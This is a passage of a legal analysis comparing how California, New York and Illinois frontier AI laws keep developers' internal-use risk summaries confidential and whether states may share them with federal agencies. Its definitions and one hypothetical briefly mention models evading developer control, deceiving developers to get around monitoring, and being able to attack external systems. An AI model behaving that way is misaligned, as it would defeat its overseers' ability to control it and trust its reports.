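# Confidentiality Rules in State Frontier AI Laws and the Sharing of Risk Assessments with the Federal Government

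## What developers must publish and what they report in confidence

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires the largest artificial intelligence developers to report on whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers publish some of this information and send the rest in confidence to a state agency. The confidential part includes a periodic summary of the catastrophic risks that a developer finds in its in-house use of its models. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so state offices are starting to hold information that federal officials who deal with weapons, cyberattacks and emergencies might badly want. The three states have different rules on whether those offices may share it with the federal government.

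### The three laws

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

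Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modeled on the other two laws. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no later date for the internal-use summaries, so that duty should start on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three filing duties in force, and the other two begin in less than a month.

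### Whom and what the laws cover

The three states define their core terms in almost the same words. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples. Smaller frontier developers have some duties but do not have to send internal-use summaries.

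A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
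- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Information that is publicly available elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government do not count as sources of catastrophic risk.

A *critical safety incident* is an event, where a catastrophic risk is a possibility. The laws list four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
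- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can arise before anyone is hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July 2025 hearing, analyzed an earlier version of California's bill that counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights as an incident, whether or not anyone was harmed. By September the legislature had narrowed the list of incidents.

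Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it could evade its monitoring and attack external computer systems. The developer has found a catastrophic risk, but it has not had a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the test was designed to elicit the behavior. It therefore has nothing to report under the incident rules. Until the company releases the model, the internal-use summary is the only routine filing from which the state would learn of the finding.

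### Six streams of information

The laws create up to six kinds of document, with different authors and different readers.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones include risk assessments | At or before a model's release | Anyone, with redactions |
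| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The receiving agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Selected staff of the receiving agency; in Illinois possibly also of the Attorney General |
| Employee report (California and Illinois) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | At any time | The Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague; in Illinois also the receiving agency |
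| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | An independent auditor whom the developer hires | Yearly | Anyone, with redactions |

The safety framework is a company's standing description of how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the risk from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight. The transparency report covers a particular model. In both documents, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes the kind of material it removed, explains why, and keeps the full text for five years. The laws give developers this right only for the documents they publish, not for the summaries they send to the state.

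California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to state guidance cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

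In California, the filings go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. New York chose a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register through DIGIT's portal by January 1, 2027. In Illinois, the filings go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

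The default interval for summaries is three months in each state. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. Current guidance from the New York department calls for each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois have the same ceiling for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one.

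Employee reports come from staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. In California and Illinois, a developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or punish them for doing so. New York's act has no such provision.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law that includes the duty to send internal-use summaries. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the state ordinarily gets the same redacted report as the public.

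### Why internal use has a stream of its own

A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. Giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A model used only by the developer's own staff therefore never requires a transparency report, no matter how capable it is or how long they use it.

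Companies do use models internally before releasing them, and these are often their best models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. The gap between internal use and release has since tended to shrink. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

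The in-house version of a model can also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them access to proprietary code and the ability to launch training runs. No outside customer gets a model like this. Their larger point is that regulators can see less of internal use. When a product is on the market, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart, so a regulator can learn a fair amount without asking the developer. Internal use produces none of these signals, so the state knows only what the company tells it.

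A quarterly summary may give the state too little information, or give it too late. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose. Quarterly reporting is also slow by the field's standards. If New York's current filing dates had applied in the spring of 2026, a summary for January to March would have been due on April 30, more than three weeks after Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview.

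The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their own websites. By the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its next analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the drafters had replaced this requirement with one to send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The committee listed this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then adopted the same arrangement.

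### Three meanings of "confidential"

People who call the summaries confidential can mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

All three states exempt incident reports and reports on internal-use risk from public-records requests. Members of the public can ordinarily ask a government office for the documents it holds, but the office need not release exempt ones. Two of the exemptions cite the wrong section. New York's refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, although the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The Illinois exemption for employee reports refers to section 30, although the employee protections are in section 20. A court would probably overlook both errors.

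A public-records exemption covers only the office's duty to release a document to outsiders who request it, not what else the office may do with the document. For example, CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get California's incident reports through records requests, but that the reports can go to legislators and the governor.

A need-to-know rule limits which of an agency's own staff may open a document it holds. In California, Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to ensure that only personnel with a specific need to know the information can see reports related to internal use. Illinois has the same rule and also applies it to the Attorney General. New York's rule is somewhat looser. It requires "reasonable" precautions and limits access to personnel "authorized to know."

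A document would be *barred from passing to another government* if a rule prohibited the state agency from sending it to, say, a federal department, even one that would keep it just as confidential. Neither an exemption nor a need-to-know rule is such a bar, though one could argue that a strict need-to-know rule has the same effect.

An incident report about internal use is exempt from public-records requests, and the need-to-know rule appears to cover it too, since it is a report "related to internal use." But California and Illinois expressly allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government. All three states exempt the internal-use summaries from public-records requests and limit which staff can see them, but none has enacted an express ban on sharing them with the federal government. New York lists the summaries among the documents its office may share, while California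 and Illinois list incident reports but not the summaries.

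## California's rules on passing on a risk summary

Whether Cal OES may send an internal-use summary to the federal government depends mainly on section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added. The section neither expressly permits nor expressly forbids this. A lawyer could argue either position from the section's wording, the rest of the act, two older California statutes, and the changes legislators made to the bill in its last weeks.

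Suppose a developer writes in its risk summary that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The Cal OES employee who reads it is a cybersecurity specialist and needs help from chemists at a federal agency to judge how serious this is. May the employee send them the summary?

### What each clause does

Subdivision (b)(1) requires Cal OES to set up a way for large frontier developers to submit their summaries "confidentially," a word the California Legislature did not define. The clause covers only how a summary reaches the agency, though a developer could take the word as a promise that the summary will stay there.

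The need-to-know rule in (b)(2) covers both the summaries and incident reports about internal use. Cal OES can identify those reports because its incident form must include a question about internal use. The rule limits access to "personnel" but does not specify whose personnel.

The sharing clause, (e)(1), allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The verb is "may," so neither office has to send anything. The clause sets no conditions on sharing, such as warning the developer, waiting for an emergency or getting a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. Under (e)(2), the sender must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but can still send the report after doing so.

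Subdivision (f) is the exemption from the California Public Records Act, and it covers incident reports, employee reports and internal-use summaries alike.

Cal OES also has two duties toward incident reports that it does not have toward the summaries. It must review every incident report that a developer files, and from January 2027 it must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly account of those reports with the names removed. The floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar distinction when it relayed the expected costs, stating that Cal OES would "receive" the summaries and "review" the incident reports. It also relayed that the agency's ongoing work under the bill might cost a few million dollars a year.

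| Rule | Incident reports | Employee reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES must review them | Yes, if a developer files them | No | No |
| Need-to-know rule applies | If related to internal use | Possibly, if related to internal use | Yes |
| State may send them to the federal government | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
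| Included in a yearly anonymized report | Yes | Yes, by the Attorney General | No |

### How the summaries missed the sharing clause

The sharing clause predates the confidential summaries. It was among the amendments that the bill's author accepted for a committee hearing on July 16, 2025, when the bill still required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, apart from redactions. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that, without the clause, the Attorney General would be the only official to see the incident reports required by that version. The committee worried that people "in a position to respond" would miss serious risks.

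That first clause covered incident reports, employee reports and summaries of safety audits. It did not cover internal-use assessments, which federal officials could have read on the developer's public website anyway.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the successive versions of the bill, shows how this changed. On September 2, the drafters removed the audit requirement and struck the audit summaries from the sharing clause. On September 5, they rewrote much of the bill:

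- Confidential summaries to Cal OES replaced publication of the internal-use assessments.
- The need-to-know rule appeared for the first time.
- The public-records exemption now covered the summaries.
- The sharing clause now named Cal OES as a second office that could send reports, and the duty to "strongly consider" the risks followed it.

The drafters did not add the summaries to the sharing clause. No version of that clause from July onward covered internal-use assessments in any form.

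With the September 5 amendments, federal officials lost the prospect of receiving threshold reports as well as the published assessments. Under earlier drafts, developers had to report an incident when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for dangerous capability, and the Attorney General could have sent that report to the federal government. The drafters deleted this kind of incident.

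Legislators had little time to notice the change. The committee held a second hearing on September 11 because the bill had changed so much since July, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, eight days after the summaries became confidential, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

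### The case that California bars sharing

The simplest argument against sharing is that the Legislature listed what may be shared and left the summaries off the list. When a legislature lists some things, courts often infer that it meant to exclude similar things it did not list. The drafting history strongly supports that inference here. The sharing clause and the public-records exemption are a few lines apart, and the drafters changed both on September 5, adding the summaries to the exemption but not to the sharing clause. If they had forgotten about the summaries, they would have left them out of both.

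The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also supports this reading. The committee wrote that the amendments "grant" the Attorney General discretion to share reports. There would have been nothing to grant if a state office could already share any document that no law required it to withhold. The committee seems to have assumed that an office needs permission to share a document, and no one gave permission to share the summaries.

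Two later subdivisions, (h) and (i), also deal with the federal government. They let Cal OES designate a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict as California's. A developer can then meet its state incident-reporting duty by following the federal standard, even if that means sending no report to California. The Legislature therefore provided for federal involvement in two places without mentioning the summaries in either. The duty to send summaries is in a different section, 22757.12, which this arrangement does not cover.

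Opponents of sharing would also rely on the need-to-know rule. In a sentence about what Cal OES must do, "personnel" most naturally means people who work for Cal OES, perhaps including its contractors. Once a summary is on a federal computer, Cal OES cannot control who opens it and would struggle to show that it had taken "all necessary precautions."

Critics of the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. They asked for "ironclad safeguards" in a letter quoted in the floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their concern was theft and spying, not sharing with federal agencies, but such sharing would create more copies that could be stolen.

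The text does not support reading the need-to-know rule as a ban on sharing written for the summaries alone, because the rule also covers incident reports about internal use, which the sharing clause expressly lets Cal OES send to the federal government. If the rule kept every such report inside the agency, it would contradict that clause. Opponents can reasonably answer that the sharing clause makes an exception for incident reports but not for the summaries. But that argument again depends on what the Legislature left off the list, and the need-to-know rule adds little to it.

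New York's law expressly lists the summaries as shareable, which shows that a legislature can easily write this permission if it wants to. But the law is weak evidence about California, because New York adopted that text after California had finished its own.

### The case that California allows sharing

Supporters of sharing can first point out that the act does not prohibit sending a summary to another government. The drafters knew how to write such a restriction, because they said that Cal OES "shall not include" in its yearly account of incidents any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

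The argument from the list would also wrongly keep the summaries from state officials. The sharing clause names the federal government alongside the Legislature, the Governor and other state agencies. If Cal OES may not send the summaries to the federal government because the clause doesn't mention summaries, it may not send them to any of the others either. That would exclude the Governor, whose office includes Cal OES, and the Attorney General, the only official allowed to sue a developer for failing to send a proper summary or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could hardly bring such a case without reading the summary.

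A court would almost certainly let Cal OES hand over the document for that purpose. If so, some sharing is lawful even though the sharing clause does not mention it, and the clause's list cannot be complete. Opponents could argue more narrowly that Cal OES has an implied power to share with other parts of the state government but needs express permission to send documents to a different government. That position is defensible and probably the best version of their case, but nothing in the text makes that distinction, and the clause treats federal and state recipients alike.

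The public-records exemption is no obstacle to passing on a risk summary, since it concerns only requests from the public. In Section 6 of the act, the California Legislature justified the exemption on the ground that details in the exempt reports could endanger people or interfere with an emergency response "if disclosed to the public." In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly described the late change to the bill as taking the assessments out of "public disclosure requirements."

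Section 6 is weak evidence that the Legislature was worried about publication and not about sharing the summary with federal chemists, though supporters could draw that conclusion and it may well be true. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any limit on the public's access to government records. Section 6 focuses on the public because it exists to meet that requirement.

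Under section 5(b), courts are to interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which include alerting policymakers to serious risks and giving "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. According to the July analysis, the expert report on which the bill drew, by a working group that Governor Newsom had convened, also suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to evaluate risks. Sending the nerve-agent summary to a federal chemist would fit well with those purposes and that suggestion. But the act is also meant to keep the summaries confidential. An instruction to interpret a statute liberally can help a court choose between two meanings that the words allow, but it does not let the court add an item to a list.

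Two older statutes are more helpful in practice. One is the California Emergency Services Act, under which Cal OES operates. The act makes it state policy to coordinate emergency work with the federal government as far as possible. It also makes the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the web page for SB 53 filings, responsible for coordinating the sharing of cybersecurity information with federal agencies.

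SB 53 did not repeal any of this. Under Section 5(c), its duties add to those in other laws and relieve nobody of them. But a general policy of coordination does not override a specific rule about who may see a document. The Emergency Services Act is most useful for interpreting the need-to-know rule. If working with federal agencies is part of Cal OES's job, it is easier to argue that a federal specialist can have a "specific need to know."

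The other statute is section 7921.505 of the Government Code, part of the Public Records Act. An agency that releases an exempt document to a member of the public ordinarily gives up the exemption and can no longer refuse the document to other people who ask. Under section 7921.505, the agency keeps the exemption when it gives the document to another government agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorized in writing may then obtain the information, and that agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.

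This section settles what happens to the exemption after an agency has shared a document. It leaves open whether the agency was entitled to share it, although people sometimes describe the section as a license to share exempt documents. It still helps supporters by showing that California law treats confidential exchange between governments differently from publication, and that governments can make such exchanges without a special clause in every statute. It also removes one practical objection to sending the summary to the chemists, because Cal OES would keep the right to refuse a journalist's request for the same document.

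Its conditions also resemble the need-to-know rule. If a federal agency agreed in writing to keep a summary confidential and named the few people who would read it, Cal OES could fairly claim to be limiting access to personnel with a specific need to know. Its claim would be much weaker if it just emailed the file to a department.

### Which reading is stronger

The answer depends on how Cal OES shares the summaries. For routine forwarding, the restrictive reading is clearly the better one. If Cal OES forwarded every summary to a federal agency each quarter, it would be treating the summaries just like incident reports. The drafters could have allowed that on September 5 by adding a few words to a clause they were already editing. They did not, and a court would probably enforce the text as they left it. Routine forwarding also fits badly with a *specific* need to know, since nobody can say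 in advance that a federal reader will need a summary that has not yet arrived.

The permissive reading is somewhat stronger in the nerve-agent case, though not strong enough for an official to rely on without legal advice. Cal OES would be sending one summary, for a stated reason, to named specialists who had agreed to keep it confidential. No clause forbids this, the need-to-know rule can accommodate it, and the Legislature's reasons for secrecy do not apply to it. The omission from the sharing clause still counts against it, but it cannot mean that the summaries never leave Cal OES, because the Attorney General has to be able to see them.

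Much of the uncertainty arises because the text does not specify whether a California agency needs express permission to show another government a document that it holds in confidence. If the agency needs permission, it cannot share the summaries, because the sharing clause omits them. Otherwise, the clause is best read as reassuring officials that they may send certain reports and warning them to consider the risks first. The July analysis suggests that legislators assumed permission was necessary, but section 7921.505 fits better with the view that it is not. The chemist's case depends more on this question than on the meaning of "personnel," which a court could fairly easily read broadly or narrowly.

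Cal OES could tell developers how it intends to apply the rule, but SB 53 does not require it to. The only Cal OES regulations the act expressly provides for are those designating federal incident-reporting standards, and a court would not have to accept the office's interpretation of a disputed clause.

Even where the sharing clause plainly applies, Cal OES does not have to send anything, and the act sets no penalty for withholding a report. If the office does send a summary, a developer that objects might sue. California's lawyers may therefore advise against sharing even when they would expect to win in court.

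The confidentiality rules bind Cal OES but not the developer that wrote the summary, so Cal OES can ask the developer to send its own copy to the federal chemists. The legal question matters when the developer refuses or there is no time to ask.

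## How New York and Illinois wrote the same rule differently

New York's law settles the question that California's left open. Section 1422(5) of the General Business Law lets DIGIT, the office that receives the internal-use summaries, send them to "other governmental entities." If the nerve-agent summary arrived in New York, an employee there could forward it to federal chemists without guessing what an omission from a list implies. Illinois legislators wrote their law after the other two and mostly followed California's.

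### New York's sharing clause

The codified text, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), treats incident reports and internal-use summaries alike. The office may send either at its discretion, and the clause gives examples of what it might weigh:

- the severity of an incident;
- potential ongoing risks;
- legal or regulatory obligations;
- the need to coordinate with other agencies or "other entities";
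- the availability of information.

These factors are only examples, so the office could also consider whether its own staff can judge a claim about chemistry. Severity matters only for incidents, so the ongoing risk and the need for coordination are likely to count most for a summary, which may describe a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

The clause names only one recipient, the state Attorney General. The office must consider sending the Attorney General reports and summaries "as appropriate," but it need not send them. In California, by contrast, a court would have to infer that the Attorney General may see the summaries. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and so should have staff who can read the documents.

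New York's rule on trade secrets is much looser than California's. California officials must "strongly consider" trade-secret and security risks before they send a report. New York's office "may consider" the same risks "at its discretion," so it could lawfully forward a summary without considering trade secrets at all. The difference would matter mostly in court. A developer suing California could argue that officials had skipped a required step, while one suing New York would need an argument that is harder to prove, such as that the decision was arbitrary.

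Gluck suggests in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a table for the Future of Privacy Forum, that New York's listed factors may give developers clearer expectations about when information could be shared. That seems optimistic, since the list is open-ended and the office decides how much each factor counts.

New York's clause also keeps a forwarded report exempt from the state's public-records law without requiring the recipient to promise confidentiality. California keeps a shared document exempt only if the recipient makes that promise. If New York's office wants a federal agency to promise confidentiality, it has to ask.

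Developers could easily miss the office's power to forward summaries. Two law-firm alerts, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, mention only incident reports when describing what the office may share. Gluck's table includes the wording on summaries, but its comparison of the two states' sharing rules discusses only incident reports. A company that relied on these guides might write a franker summary than it would want federal officials to read.

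### Who counts as another governmental entity

The act does not define "other governmental entities," but in ordinary English the phrase includes federal agencies. The same phrase appears in the act's registration rules, which require each large frontier developer to name a contact person to answer inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities." It would be odd if that person could ignore a question from a federal department.

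Someone could argue for excluding federal agencies on two grounds. First, the drafters wrote "federal authorities" elsewhere in section 1422, where they let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard, so they could have named the federal government here too if they had meant to include it. Second, the promise that forwarded reports stay exempt refers to New York's public-records law, which does not bind federal agencies, so legislators may have had other New York offices in mind.

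Neither argument is strong. The passage on federal standards concerns only federal rules, so a broader phrase would have been wrong there. The exemption is also useful when the recipient is federal, because it stops a journalist from arguing that the office gave up its right to refuse a request by showing the document to an outsider. A court would very probably hold that federal agencies qualify.

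Other states should qualify for the same reasons. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel for states to share confidential frontier AI reports. This is more practical because New York gave the job of handling these reports to a financial regulator. But each state's public-records law would govern its copy, and New York cannot create an exemption in another state's law.

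The phrase literally covers foreign governments too. A judge might doubt that New York's legislature meant to let a state office send weapons-related findings abroad, especially when the legislature made weighing national security optional. Federal export controls could also forbid sending some technical details, even if New York law allows it. The office would be unwise to send findings abroad without asking the federal government first.

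The office could clear up much of this itself. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) gives the office a general power to adopt regulations, including on "sharing plans and protocols." That phrase could mean either protocols for sharing information or a duty on developers to share their own plans. Either way, the general power should support a rule on which governments may receive summaries and on what terms. Neither California's law nor Illinois's gives its receiving agency such broad rulemaking power.

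### Two mistakes in New York's exemptions

One mistake is that subdivision 6 of section 1422 cites the wrong section number. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but section 1421 does not require developers to send the state such reports.

The mistake probably came from copying California's law. The California Legislature put the duty to send summaries in the section on public transparency, and its exemption correctly refers to that section. New York's drafters moved the duty into the section on reporting but seem to have kept the cross-reference to the transparency section, which is section 1421 in New York's law. Read literally, this part of the exemption would protect nothing, and courts try to avoid such readings.

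The other mistake is that the provision keeping forwarded documents exempt applies to "any report" the office sends to another governmental entity, even though the two sentences before it distinguish reports from summaries. A journalist who asked the New York Attorney General for a forwarded summary could argue that it is not a "report" and has lost its protection.

The Attorney General could point out that the act uses "report" loosely, since both the access rule and subdivision 6 use the word for documents about internal-use risk. Subdivision 6 also exempts those documents whichever office holds them. This is a good answer, but it relies on the provision with the wrong cross-reference, so a court would have to overlook that error to correct the other one. A court probably would, because the legislature plainly meant to keep the summaries from the public.

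Both mistakes in the bill were still in the codified law when Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* was checked on October 24, 2026. The legislature could fix them by changing a section number and adding the words "or summary."

### Illinois's narrower clause

In section 15 of its act, the Illinois General Assembly copied California's need-to-know rule almost word for word but added the Attorney General. This suggests that the Attorney General's staff may also read reports on internal use. But developers send their summaries only to the agency, so the Attorney General would have to get them from there.

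The sharing clause lets either office send incident reports to the same kinds of recipients as California's clause does, including the federal government. As in California, the office must strongly consider the risks first. The clause does not mention the summaries.

It also does not mention employee reports, although California's does. Employees can still report directly to a federal authority, so the omission matters only when an employee has reported just to the state. Illinois officials would then have no express permission to share the report and might have to ask the employee to repeat it to the federal government.

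The argument that the state may not forward summaries is stronger in Illinois than in California. California's legislators could not have copied New York's clause, because they finished first. The Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor on June 26, 2026, three months after Hochul signed New York's amendment. The bill's drafters clearly knew the New York law, because the Illinois act has New York's 72-hour deadline, registration scheme and higher penalties for repeat violations. They could have copied New York's sharing clause too, but they used a shortened version of California's.

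One of the best arguments for sharing in California is that the sharing clause's list cannot be complete, because the Attorney General needs the summaries to enforce the law. That argument is also weaker in Illinois, where the need-to-know rule already accounts for access by the Attorney General. Supporters of sharing could still argue that a strict reading would keep the summaries from the Governor, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted, but this gives less support for sharing with the federal government.

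#### Audit reports

From 2028, Illinois will have yearly audit reports, which the other two states lack. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Federal officials can download the redacted copy because it is public.

The developer keeps the unredacted report and may still apply its redactions if the agency or the Attorney General asks for access. The act exempts any unredacted version "in the possession of" either office from public-records requests, so the drafters expected that one of them might obtain it. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. The sharing clause does not mention audit reports, so the state would have no clearer permission to forward the unredacted version than to forward a summary.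 California's July 2025 draft would have let the state share summaries of safety audits, but Illinois adopted audits without that permission.

Federal officials may not lose much by this. The auditor examines whether the developer has followed the rules and how good its internal controls are. The auditor's report might show that a company had failed to send its summaries, but it does not have to describe the dangers those summaries should have covered.

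#### When the Illinois summaries begin

The duty to send summaries, in section 10(e) of the Illinois act, has no separate start date, so it begins when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise gives a 2028 start date only for the framework and the audit.

A developer can have assessments to summarize under subsection (e) even before it must have a framework. The subsection covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, while transparency reports must cover assessments conducted under the developer's framework. Large developers should also have frameworks already, because California requires them.

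In California and New York, following a future designated federal standard could replace the state's incident-reporting rules, but developers would still have to send the summaries. In Illinois, a developer that follows the federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets that standard. Morrison Foerster reads this as covering only the corresponding state requirements, and under that reading the summaries would still be required. A developer could argue that the provision is broader and stop sending them.

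### Who sets the filing schedule

California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. If a company chose to file twice a year, Cal OES could object that this was unreasonable, but could not veto it.

New York's office can veto a less frequent filing schedule, and Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating one with it. The office could set conditions for its approval, for example by accepting two filings a year only if the company promises to report serious findings at once.

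The Illinois law is unclear about whether the agency must agree to the developer's schedule. The developer sets the schedule, as in California, and must tell both state offices in writing. A phrase about later updates then ends with "agreed upon by the Agency." Grammatically, this could refer to the updates alone. Morrison Foerster applies it to the schedule, which is the better reading because the phrase closely follows New York's.

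One state could therefore hold a more recent summary from the same company than another. For example, a developer might file every six months in California while New York required quarterly filings.

### New York as a route to Washington

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to send summaries starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who may change the three-month schedule | The developer alone | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, probably only if the agency agrees |
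| Who may read the summaries | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorized to know | Personnel with a specific need to know, possibly including the Attorney General's |
| What the state may expressly send to the federal government | Incident and employee reports | Incident reports and summaries, if federal agencies are "governmental entities" | Incident reports |
| Trade-secret and security risks | Officials must strongly consider them | The office may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
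| Models covered | No stated geographic limit | Only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No geographic limit on the duty to send summaries |

From 2027, a developer may send much the same summary to three states, but only New York will have express power to forward it. A federal official who wants a copy from a state should ask New York first, because the other two would need a difficult legal argument to share it.

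However, the New York copy may leave out the most important model. Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's act limits the law to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The law probably covers a new model if engineers in a company's Manhattan office use it. But if the company considers the model so dangerous that it allows only a small team in San Francisco to use it, on computers outside New York, it could omit the model from its New York summary and report it only elsewhere. A careful company is most likely to restrict the models that most need federal attention.

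Someone in New York also has to notice the problem. The office must review the incident reports that developers file, but it does not have to review the summaries. The office is also very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in late September, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

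The office should be able to grow, because large developers must pay its running costs. A new state center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and review safety frameworks with the office, according to The Paypers. Binghamton is a public university, so the office could arguably send summaries there too, as another "governmental entity."

Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, since President Trump had directed agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. If the federal government persuaded a court to strike down New York's act, it would lose the only state filing that it could clearly receive.

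For now, New York is a practical route for obtaining a particular document that someone already knows to ask for. It is less reliable for early warning, because a small office would have to find the dangerous passage unprompted. In California, a Cal OES employee who read about the nerve agent could help by urging colleagues in New York to look closely at the same company's latest filing. This would reveal much less than sending them the summary.

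## Why the summaries are kept secret

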